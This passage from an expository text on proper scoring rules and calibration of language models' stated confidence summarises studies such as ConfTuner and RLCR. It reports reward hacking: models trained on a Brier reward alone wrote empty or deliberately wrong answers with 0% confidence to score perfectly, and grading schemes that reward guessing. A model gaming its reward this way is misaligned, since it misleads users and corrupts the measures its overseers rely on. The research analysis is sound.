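But a meagre set can still be probable. Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, points out that the sequences of coin tosses in which heads come up half the time in the long run also form a meagre set, and expecting a fair coin to produce one of them is hardly arrogant. She also quotes Brian Skyrms's reply to sceptics who ask why a thinker should dismiss a possibility with probability zero. His answer is that the probability is the thinker's own degree of belief, so the thinker already believes that the possibility won't come about. This reply defends the thinker's consistency, but it gives nobody else a reason to trust the thinker's forecasts, since the certainty comes from the same credences as the forecasts.

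### How calibration affects the score

*The calibration question* (1984) objects that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event. They do affect a forecaster's average score, however, and we can calculate by how much. Group her forecasts by the probability she stated. If she said q in one group and the events in it happened with frequency f, her average Brier loss in that group is

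f(1 − q)² + (1 − f)q² = (q − f)² + f(1 − f).

This is the same identity that made her immodest, with the actual frequency in place of her credence. When she said 90% and 60% of the events happened, her loss of 0.33 consisted of 0.09 for the gap between 90% and 60%, and 0.24 that she would have lost even by saying 60%. (She also expected to lose 0.09, but that is a coincidence.)

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) credits this two-part split to Sanders. Allan Murphy's version of 1973 has three parts. Let b be the base rate, the frequency of the event over all the forecasts. Then

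Brier score = average of (q − f)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b),

where the averages weight each group by its share of the forecasts. The first term is the calibration error, which meteorologists call reliability. The second is the resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes it as the variance the forecasts would have if each were corrected to the frequency in its group. The last term, the uncertainty, depends only on the events.

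For the earlier example of ten days, which compared the forecaster with a rival who always stated the base rate, the three parts are:

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hers: 80% and 10% | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.240 | 0.225 |
| Her rival's: always 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Hers, corrected to the actual 60% and 20% | 0 | 0.040 | 0.240 | 0.200 |

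The forecaster's rival has no calibration error, but no resolution either. The forecaster's resolution more than makes up for her own calibration error. She could do better still by correcting her figures to remove that error, which would leave her resolution unchanged.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that every strictly proper score splits in this way, with a different measure of distance in place of the squared differences, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the log score. Whether good resolution makes up for poor calibration can therefore depend on the rule. If the forecaster had said 5% instead of 10%, she would still have beaten her rival on the Brier score (0.231 to his 0.240) but lost to him on the log score (0.709 to his 0.673).

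Language models show the same trade-off. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared measures of confidence on 842 questions put to small Qwen2.5 models. For one measure, verbalized confidence, the models chose one of five labels, which the researchers converted to probabilities. Another was the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. Verbalized confidence had the lower ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, but the worse Brier score, 0.171 against 0.147. It stayed close to the models' overall success rate of 28% and had only half the resolution of the agreement measure. Choosing between the two by ECE would therefore have favored the one that separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

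Because the uncertainty term depends on the questions, Brier scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked six models to forecast events from a prediction market, without letting them search for information. Claude Opus's score improved from 0.207 on events from before its training cutoff to 0.193 on later ones, which it could not have read about. The score improved because the later questions had more lopsided outcomes, which reduced the uncertainty from 0.233 to 0.215. Its calibration error also fell, from 0.023 to 0.012, but its resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034, so these two changes together made the score slightly worse.

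On the later events, the four Claude models in the study scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while a forecaster who always stated the base rate would have scored 0.216. The smaller of two Qwen models scored 0.234, worse than the base rate. The comparison is demanding in one respect, because Li and colleagues calculated the base rate from the outcomes, so no forecaster could have known it exactly.

### Doubting one's own credences

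A forecaster can be immodest and still doubt that her credences are rational. Philosophers also call this doubt "modesty". Carr (2019), in *A modesty proposal*, gives the example of Jane, who has a credence of 50% in some hypothesis. A reliable friend tells her that her tea almost certainly contains "agnosticillin", an undetectable drug that makes people's credences too high or too low for their evidence. In fact nobody drugged her, and 50% is what her evidence supports. But she can't know this, so she should doubt that her credence is rational. Since she has no more reason to raise it than to lower it, she keeps it at 50%.

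Jane is still strictly immodest. Under the Brier score, she expects a penalty of 0.25 with her credence of 50%, and 0.29 with a credence of 30% or 70%. She is immodest because she expects her credence to score better than any other particular number, but she still doubts whether it matches the credence her evidence supports, whatever that is.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call the two senses of modesty "orthogonal", and one of their examples shows how they fit together. There are two possible situations, A and B. In A, the rational credence in being in A is 70%. In B, it is 40%. A thinker who is in fact in A has the rational credence of 70%, but she gives a 30% chance to B, and so to the possibility that she ought to have 40%. By her own credences, she expects these Brier losses:

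- 0.21 from her own 70%
- 0.30 from switching to 40%
- 0.11 from having the rational credence, whichever it is.

She would gladly take the last option, but she does not know which number it requires.

The two attitudes conflict only under further assumptions, which Carr argues accuracy-first epistemology usually makes. If a rational person knows the correct rule for choosing her starting credences and can work out its consequences, she knows which starting credences are rational. She might still be unsure what her evidence is, but Miriam Schoenfield has shown that, on the standard way of modelling plans for responding to evidence, the plan she expects to be most accurate makes her certain of it. Carr thinks a different model could leave room for doubt about evidence, but she is less hopeful about leaving room for doubt about which starting credences are rational or how to update them.

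By Dawid's theorem, a coherent forecaster who gets feedback and is sure that she will always update by conditionalization can't doubt that she will be calibrated in the long run, though she may still doubt that today's 90% is rational. Jane need not be sure that she will always update this way. If she thinks someone may drug her next week, her later forecasts may not follow from her present credences, and the theorem does not apply to her.

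### What a strictly proper rule offers a trainer

Someone training a model can use a strictly proper rule without relying on anyone's credences. The inequality that defines strict propriety holds whatever the probability p represents. If p is the actual frequency of an event, reporting that frequency gives the lowest actual average loss.

Suppose a trainer wants a function that takes an input, such as a radar image, and reports a probability of rain. She scores each report by a strictly proper rule and averages the scores over real outcomes. If every function from inputs to reports is available, she can choose the best report for each input separately, which is the actual probability of rain given that input. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a key property of proper losses and notes that the resulting function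 is also calibrated.

If the probabilities in the earlier radar example are the actual frequencies, the best function reports 31% after a clear image and 97% after any other. Its average Brier loss is 0.075, compared with 0.16 for always stating the base rate of 80%. It still can't distinguish one clear image from another, so it reports 31% after all of them, including those before wet days. Bröcker proves that, under any strictly proper score, no other forecast based on the same information does as well on average.

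Błasiok and colleagues also give a test for calibration alone. Under a strictly proper rule, a function is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its reports would lower its average loss. The forecaster who says 90% when 60% of the events happen fails, since changing every 90% to 60% lowers her loss from 0.33 to 0.24. Someone who always states the base rate passes, although a function that used the radar images would do much better. A miscalibrated function therefore can't have the lowest average loss when every function is available, but Błasiok and colleagues warn that it can when training searches only a limited family of functions.

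## Confidence learned from text prediction and from supervised fine-tuning

Most of a language model's training uses the log score, a strictly proper scoring rule. During pretraining, the first stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at each point in a passage. The log score is based on the probability it gave to the token that follows. The probability of a passage is the product of its token probabilities, so the log score for the passage is the sum of the log scores for its tokens.

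### What the log score on text rewards

A model gets the lowest average loss when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the training text. Such a model is calibrated about what people write, but what people write is not always true. Suppose 40% of the texts that contain "the capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney". The probability for "Sydney" that minimizes loss is then 40%, although Sydney is not the capital.

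A model's confidence in an answer can also differ from the probability it gives to any one wording of that answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out that a model could name the capital of France by writing "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Its confidence in Paris is the sum of the probabilities of all such answers, and each may be small even if the sum is close to 1.

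Even if the training text contained no errors and only one wording for each fact, a model trained with the log score would still produce false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as an example. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a model that has to name a date can do no better than give each one a probability of about 1/365. These probabilities are calibrated, but the model writes only one date, without its probability, and that date is wrong about 364 times out of 365.

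Kalai and colleagues turn this into a general bound by comparing writing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. Any model can be used as a classifier that counts a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least twice this classifier's error rate, minus two terms that are usually small. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the bound is roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of all birthdays wrong.

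One of the small terms measures miscalibration as the gap between how often real texts fall above the cutoff and how often the model's own texts do. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero, because if it were large, multiplying the probabilities of all the texts above the cutoff by a common factor would lower the log loss. This is a weak kind of calibration, since a model that gives every text the same probability also has no gap. But a model that never made errors would have to be miscalibrated even by this weak standard. For example, a model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would predict text very badly.

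### Calibration over meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues measure confidence in an answer, rather than in a sentence, by sampling 50 responses to the same question and grouping them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 give the answer "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. The model is calibrated in this sense if, on questions where the most common answer has a 70% share, that answer is right about 70% of the time.

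Pretraining may produce calibration over meanings even though it does not aim for it. Nakkiran and colleagues adapt the relabelling test for calibration from Błasiok and colleagues. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when it could not lower its log loss by raising or lowering the probability of its most common answer wherever that answer has a given share, such as 70%. They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

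This adjustment is easy only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first token, because it has to start shifting probability at that token. Such a prediction is plausible when the question is the capital of France, but much less so for a math problem that the model solves by chain of thought, where it writes out its reasoning before reaching an answer.

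Only the link between calibration and loss has a complete proof, but the predictions held in over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pretrained models of all sizes were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. When the same models used chain of thought on math problems, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 responses was much lower than its accuracy.

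Many models were overconfident after post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on sample answers were both trained with the log score. They were better calibrated than a third version, which was further trained on comparisons between pairs of answers, a stage that does not use a proper score.

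### Before and after post-training

Earlier research mostly used multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is a single token such as "B", so wording does not matter. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), an early study, found that the probabilities of models such as T5 were a poor guide to how often their answers were right.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) got better results in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of questions when the prompt listed lettered answer options. Changing the last option to "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse, because even the largest model chose it too rarely. The models also had trouble judging their own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, they typically gave a probability close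 to 50% that an answer they had just written was true.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. These models seemed very poorly calibrated, but a single temperature adjustment largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, the temperature they used (2.5) raises the odds to the power 0.4, which turns a probability of 99% into about 86%. The models' probabilities were therefore still informative, but too extreme. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report contains a similar comparison, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

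Kadavath and colleagues did not find this surprising, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probabilities on whatever earns the most reward. Suppose the correctness reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a model chooses option A with probability q and option B otherwise. Its average reward is q if A is right and 1 − q if B is right, which in both cases is 1 minus the absolute-value score of q. The correctness reward therefore favours certainty in token probabilities, just as the absolute-value score does in forecasts. If A is right on 80% of similar questions, a model that chooses A 80% of the time averages 0.68, while one that always chooses A averages 0.80. The second model's token probabilities no longer show that A is wrong 20% of the time.

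### The confidence that current models state

Recent studies mostly measure verbalized confidence, the figure a model writes next to its answer. This figure is usually much too high on hard questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) tested models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, before and after correcting its mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro answered 40% of the original questions correctly, with a calibration error of 56 percentage points. The error would be this large if the model claimed about 96% confidence on almost every question, since 96 − 40 = 56.

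Correcting the questions raised the model's accuracy to 48% and lowered its calibration error to 49 points. On the revised questions alone, the error fell from 74 points to 45. Mistakes in the answer key can therefore account for part of a measured calibration error, although most of the overconfidence remained here.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found the same pattern in newer models, which routinely gave 90–100% confidence but were right far less often. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence ratings fell in that range, while Claude Fable 5's were spread over more of the scale.

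*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) examines a harder task, estimating the probability that a model could resolve open conjectures in geometry. The model solved nine of the 87 problems in the main analysis.

| Stated probability | Problems | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

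The model's average forecast was 62%, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%. Most of that score was calibration error, which was about 0.267 in Murphy's decomposition, while resolution was 0.010 and uncertainty was 0.093. The forecasts contained some information, since a solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one in about 71% of pairs. But the resolution was so small that even perfectly rescaled forecasts would have scored only slightly better than a constant forecast of 10%.

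A low calibration error can also mean that a model is usually right. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the written confidence of four older or smaller models on three sets of questions. OpenAI's o3-mini had an average ECE of 0.10 and was right 87% of the time, while Google's Gemma-3-27B had an average ECE of 0.45 and was right 52% of the time. This difference in ECE may reflect accuracy rather than self-knowledge, because each model's accuracy and ECE add up to 97%, as we would expect if both models gave about 97% confidence on every question.

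Fang and colleagues then tried to correct this overconfidence without training. Each model played 50 rounds of a game that scored its stated confidence with a version of the log score, and it saw the record of its results before answering new questions. The game alone reduced the average ECE of the four models from 0.31 to 0.28. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 0.17, largely because the models got more answers right, and doing both reduced it to 0.13.

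The best results come from *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which compared 15 models with a human tester. Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103 and the human had 0.105, although the most accurate model was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options with 25% confidence each time. *ConfidenceBench* calls Claude the best-calibrated model, but the Brier score also depends on resolution, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The human was right on 70.5% of the questions, and a constant forecast of 70.5% would have scored 0.208, so the human's better score came mostly from resolution.

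Models were also sometimes underconfident. On questions whose answers nobody could be expected to know, they tended to give 25% as their confidence even when they were right considerably more often than that.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues think that overconfident answers persist after post-training partly because of how developers grade models. When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model that lacks the answer scores higher on average by guessing. A birthday picked at random, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers this way. One open-source model, told to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

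This explains why developers who want high benchmark scores have no reason to teach their models to abstain. It does not show how much of the overconfidence comes from this pressure, since that depends on how closely post-training follows the benchmarks.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers by t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right then expects

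p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering and 0 from abstaining. The expression is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points and 90% means 9 points. They want the threshold in the instructions so that one model can do well at every threshold, by answering when its confidence is high enough and abstaining otherwise. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model does better on some tests and a bold one on others.

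Each of these gradings sets a threshold for answering, like the threshold in Alice's decision about the umbrella, so on its own it is proper but not strictly proper. With a threshold of 75%, a model that is 80% confident and one that is 99% confident both answer. Correctness-only grading is the case t = 0, where every model answers regardless of its confidence.

Averaging the gradings over all thresholds gives a strictly proper rule. Suppose the grader picks t at random between 0 and 1, and a model with confidence q answers whenever q is above t. Averaged over t, the model earns q points if its answer is right and loses −q − ln(1 − q) points if it is wrong. Measured as losses from a perfect score, these are 1 − q and −q − ln(1 − q). This is the strictly proper pair from earlier, which keeps the absolute-value score's loss for right answers and replaces its loss for wrong ones.

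The large penalties at high thresholds make this rule severe on confident errors. If the grader multiplies all the points by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, the average becomes

½ · [correctness − (correctness − q)²],

where correctness is 1 or 0. This is half the difference between the correctness reward and the Brier loss, a combination that researchers also use in reinforcement learning.

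### ConfTuner

Developers can also train the written confidence directly through supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on questions with known answers. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a version of the Brier score. The score has to be adapted because it grades a number, whereas a language model produces probabilities for tokens.

The model first answers a question and then writes "Confidence:" followed by a whole number from 0 to 100. At that point Li and colleagues take the model's probabilities for the 101 number tokens and rescale them to add up to 1. Write qᵢ for the resulting probability of the number i, and let y be 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The loss, which they call the tokenized Brier score, is

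Σ qᵢ · (y − i/100)².

This is the average Brier loss the model would get if it drew its figure at random from these probabilities. For example, a model that is equally likely to write 60% or 80% has an average loss of 0.10 if its answer is right and 0.50 if it is wrong.

Now let η be the actual chance that the answer is right. By the usual decomposition, the expected loss from writing the number i is η(1 − η) + (i/100 − η)². Averaging over the numbers the model might write gives

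η(1 − η) + Σ qᵢ · (i/100 − η)².

This is linear in the probabilities qᵢ, because it is a weighted average of fixed penalties. A weighted average is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest penalty, which belongs to the number nearest to η. If the chance is 66.7%, the model does best by always writing 67. If the chance is 70%, a model that writes 60% half the time and 80% half the time has an average confidence of exactly 70%, but it still pays an extra 0.01 for its inconsistency. (If η lies exactly halfway between two numbers, they tie.)

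The correctness reward is also linear in token probabilities, so it pushes them towards certainty. The same push is harmless here because the token "70" itself expresses uncertainty, so a model can be certain to write "70" without being certain that its answer is right. But after this training, the probability of writing "70" gives no information about whether the answer is right.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions. For confidence, they used the full percentage scale with LLaMA and a 0 to 9 scale with Qwen and Ministral. They then tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and on four other sets, which cover school mathematics (GSM8K), trivia (TriviaQA), questions with implicit reasoning steps (StrategyQA) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

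ConfTuner was compared with the original models and with three other methods. Ensemble averages the confidence a model states in response to three prompts. SaySelf trains a model to state confidence based on how consistent its sampled answers are. LACIE trains a model to prefer answers that are confident when right and unconfident when wrong. Of these three methods, LACIE had the lowest average ECE for every model.

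| Model | ECE on HotpotQA: original | ECE on HotpotQA: ConfTuner | Average ECE: original | Average ECE: LACIE | Average ECE: ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.378 | 0.340 | 0.287 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.439 | 0.368 | 0.188 |

ConfTuner needed only 2,000 questions with one answer each and about four minutes of training, while SaySelf used 90,000 questions with 100 sampled answers each. ConfTuner also improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Average AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.67 for LLaMA, from 0.62 to 0.69 for Qwen and from 0.52 to 0.68 for Ministral.

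These gains were uneven. Qwen's error on HotpotQA was still 0.42 after training on the same kind of question. The coarser scale can't account for an error this large, because its nearest number is never more than about 6 points from the true chance. Strict propriety determines where the loss is lowest, but it doesn't guarantee that training gets there. On StrategyQA, the Ensemble method had a lower ECE than ConfTuner for Qwen, and Ministral's confidence was almost unrelated to whether its answers were right (AUROC 0.51). The training questions also mattered. When Li and colleagues trained LLaMA on GSM8K instead, its ECE fell to 0.075 on GSM8K but rose to 0.231 on HotpotQA.

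Fine-tuning also changed the models' accuracy. LLaMA's fell from 36% to 33% on HotpotQA and from 71% to 67% on StrategyQA, while Ministral's rose from 38% to 43% on TruthfulQA. The tokenized Brier score does not reward fluent text, and LLaMA sometimes repeated itself or left out its confidence after training with this score alone. Li and colleagues therefore added an ordinary next-token loss when training LLaMA.

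Other comparisons suggest that much of the information was already in the models. One alternative, used by Kadavath and colleagues, measures confidence as the probability that the original LLaMA gives to its own answer being true. This separated right from wrong answers almost as well as ConfTuner, with an average AUROC of 0.67 for both, so ConfTuner's advantage was almost entirely in calibration, with an ECE of 0.11 against 0.34. Training only a new output layer on the unchanged LLaMA gave an ECE of 0.13 and an AUROC of 0.66, nearly as good as fine-tuning the whole model.

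The method also works on another model's answers. Li and colleagues trained LLaMA to rate answers by GPT-4o, a larger model whose parameters they could not change. LLaMA's ratings had an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. A model can therefore learn to state well-calibrated confidence in another model's answers from the question and answer alone.

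## Rewarding the answer and the stated confidence together

ConfTuner trains a model to rate an answer it has already written. In reinforcement learning, the model usually gets one reward for the answer and the confidence together. It can then increase its reward by changing the answer as well as the confidence, so it influences the event it is forecasting, which is whether the answer is correct.

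Suppose the reward is minus the Brier loss. An answer that is certain to be right, given with 100% confidence, gets the highest possible reward, 0, but so does an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence. If the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, giving it with 60% confidence has an expected reward of −0.24, so the model would do better to write nonsense with 0% confidence and get 0. The expected loss is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², where p is the probability that the answer is right and q is the stated confidence. A weather forecaster can't change the first term, but a model can reduce it to zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

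Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, saw this happen when they took a 7-billion-parameter model they had already trained to answer questions and trained it further with the Brier reward alone. The model began to write empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its Brier score and ECE were perfect, but its accuracy was zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a smaller model on four sets of questions, with the Brier score alone and with the log score alone. Its accuracy was below 0.1% in every case.

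### Adding a reward for being right

Damani and colleagues solve this problem by adding the correctness reward, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

c − (q − c)².

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − p) + (p − q)²] = p² − (p − q)².

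The model maximizes this for any given answer by stating q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual chance. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberate error earns nothing.

This reward is twice the average from the previous section, which rescaled Kalai and colleagues' gradings so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the reward this way, as a more stable alternative to drawing a threshold at random during training.

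The incentive to find better answers is weaker on hard questions, however. Raising the chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. With the correctness reward alone, each improvement would add 0.10.

If the log score replaces the Brier score, the expected reward for an honest report is p minus the entropy of p, which does not always rise with p.

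| Chance that the answer is right | Brier alone | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | −0.23 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, the expected reward falls until p is about 27%, then rises, returning to zero at about 65%. An answer less likely than that to be correct earns less on average than a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence.

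Suppose the reward is the log score plus 1 for a correct answer. A model that states 20% confidence then gets 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61 if its answer is right and ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it is wrong, so it is worse off for being right. If the Brier score replaces the log score, the model gets 0.36 if its answer is right and −0.04 if it is wrong, so the right answer gets a higher reward.

### How much weight correctness needs

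The same comparison gives a general condition. Let the reward be λc − S(q, c), where S is a proper loss and λ is the weight on correctness. In their appendix, Damani and colleagues prove that, with honest confidence, a likelier answer always earns at least as much as a less likely one if and only if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p from 0 to 1.

In other words, at any stated confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

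This follows from the slope of Savage's arch, the curve g(p) that gives the expected loss from an honest report. The expected reward for honest confidence is λp − g(p), so its slope is λ − g′(p). By Savage's formula, g′(p) equals the difference between the two losses, S(p, 1) − S(p, 0). The expected reward therefore never falls as p rises, as long as the arch's slope never exceeds λ.

For the Brier score the difference is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so a correctness weight of 1 is just enough. That weight is not enough for every bounded score. If we double the Brier loss and leave the weight at 1, the expected reward is 2p² − p, and a deliberate error earns a higher expected reward than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being correct. For the log score the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite weight is enough.

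A developer can still use the log score by limiting the confidence a model may state. If the stated confidence must lie between 1% and 99%, the difference is at most ln 99, so correctness needs a weight of about 4.6. Extending the range to 0.1–99.9% raises the required weight only to 6.9. A larger weight makes errors in confidence a smaller part of the total reward, but it does not change which confidence is best, because λc does not depend on q.

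Tan and colleagues extend the result, under two conditions, to rewards in which the bonus for a right answer varies with the stated confidence. First, the rewards for right and wrong answers must satisfy Schervish's equations, which make honest confidence optimal. Second, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one when the confidence is close to 0. The same then holds at every higher confidence, because as confidence rises, the reward for a right answer never falls and the reward for a wrong one never rises. Tan and colleagues also prove that every reward of this kind is a weighted average of Kalai and colleagues' threshold gradings, plus one constant for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones.

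### Training with the joint reward

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. It reasoned about each question, gave an answer, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and then stated a confidence from 0 to 1. For each training question it wrote 32 responses, and the algorithm reinforced those that earned more than the group's average. (They left out a common step that rescales the rewards within each group, which the next section discusses.)

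The researchers trained the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They had removed one or both of the two relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They tested it on 1,000 new HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

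For comparison, they trained the same model with the correctness reward alone and asked it for its confidence afterwards. They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier that estimates whether the first model's answers are right, using either the log score or the Brier score.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | Six other sets: ECE |
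|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, log classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness reward, Brier classifier | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 53.9% | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR reduced the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 with no clear loss of accuracy, given a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on each accuracy figure. The model trained only for correctness gave almost no useful confidence. Its accuracy and ECE add up to 100%, as they would if it claimed to be certain of every answer. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, while always stating 62.1%, its overall accuracy, would have scored 0.235. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering average confidence to the right level, and a smaller part from telling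 right answers from wrong ones.

On the six other sets, RLCR reduced the average ECE from 0.46 to 0.21, but the results varied widely. The ECE was 0.06 on TriviaQA, 0.30 on CommonsenseQA and 0.34 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The model answered 12% of SimpleQA and 91% of CommonsenseQA correctly. If it was overconfident throughout SimpleQA and underconfident throughout CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% and 61% respectively, so it had adjusted its confidence in the right direction but by far too little. The model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA because its constant near-certainty happened to suit easy questions. RLCR's higher average accuracy on the six sets came mostly from the two sets of mathematics problems.

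RLCR also improved calibration in two other models. Training OLMo-2-7B with RLCR instead of the correctness reward reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09, but the same change reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE only from 0.36 to 0.23. Accuracy fell by less than one point in both models.

Damani and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. On three sets of mathematics problems, the correctness reward gave an accuracy of 72.9% and an ECE of 0.26, while RLCR gave 72.7% and 0.10. Both classifiers also had an ECE of 0.10, and they separated right from wrong answers better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. However, a developer who uses a classifier has to train and run a second large model.

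RLCR caught up with the classifiers when the model was first trained on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Its ECE fell to 0.08 and its AUROC rose to 0.78. But its accuracy on five datasets outside mathematics was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without these examples. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a sentence to the prompt that warned against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

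RLCR changes the reward used in ordinary training and also asks the model to write about its uncertainty. To separate the effects of these two changes, Damani and colleagues tested each trained model with and without this written analysis.

| Training | Written analysis | HotpotQA: ECE | Six other sets: ECE | Average length on HotpotQA (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |
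| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| Correctness reward | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| Correctness reward | No | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |

The reward accounts for most of the improvement. Writing an analysis helped both models, but only a little for the one trained only for correctness. In another test, the researchers trained classifiers of three sizes to judge answers with or without the RLCR model's analysis. The analysis helped the two smaller classifiers but not the largest, which could apparently get the same information from the solution itself.

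The model's stated confidence was fairly stable across several analyses of the same answer, but less coherent across different answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. It was usually close to 1 on HotpotQA. On other datasets it was often higher, though less so than for the model trained only for correctness. The reward does not directly prevent totals above 1, because it scores each response separately.

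The confidence was still useful for choosing among answers. When the RLCR model answered a question several times, weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than a simple majority vote, averaged over HotpotQA and the six other sets. It also did better than picking the single most confident answer. Averaging the confidence from several analyses of one answer modestly improved the Brier score.

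### Deliberate errors in practice

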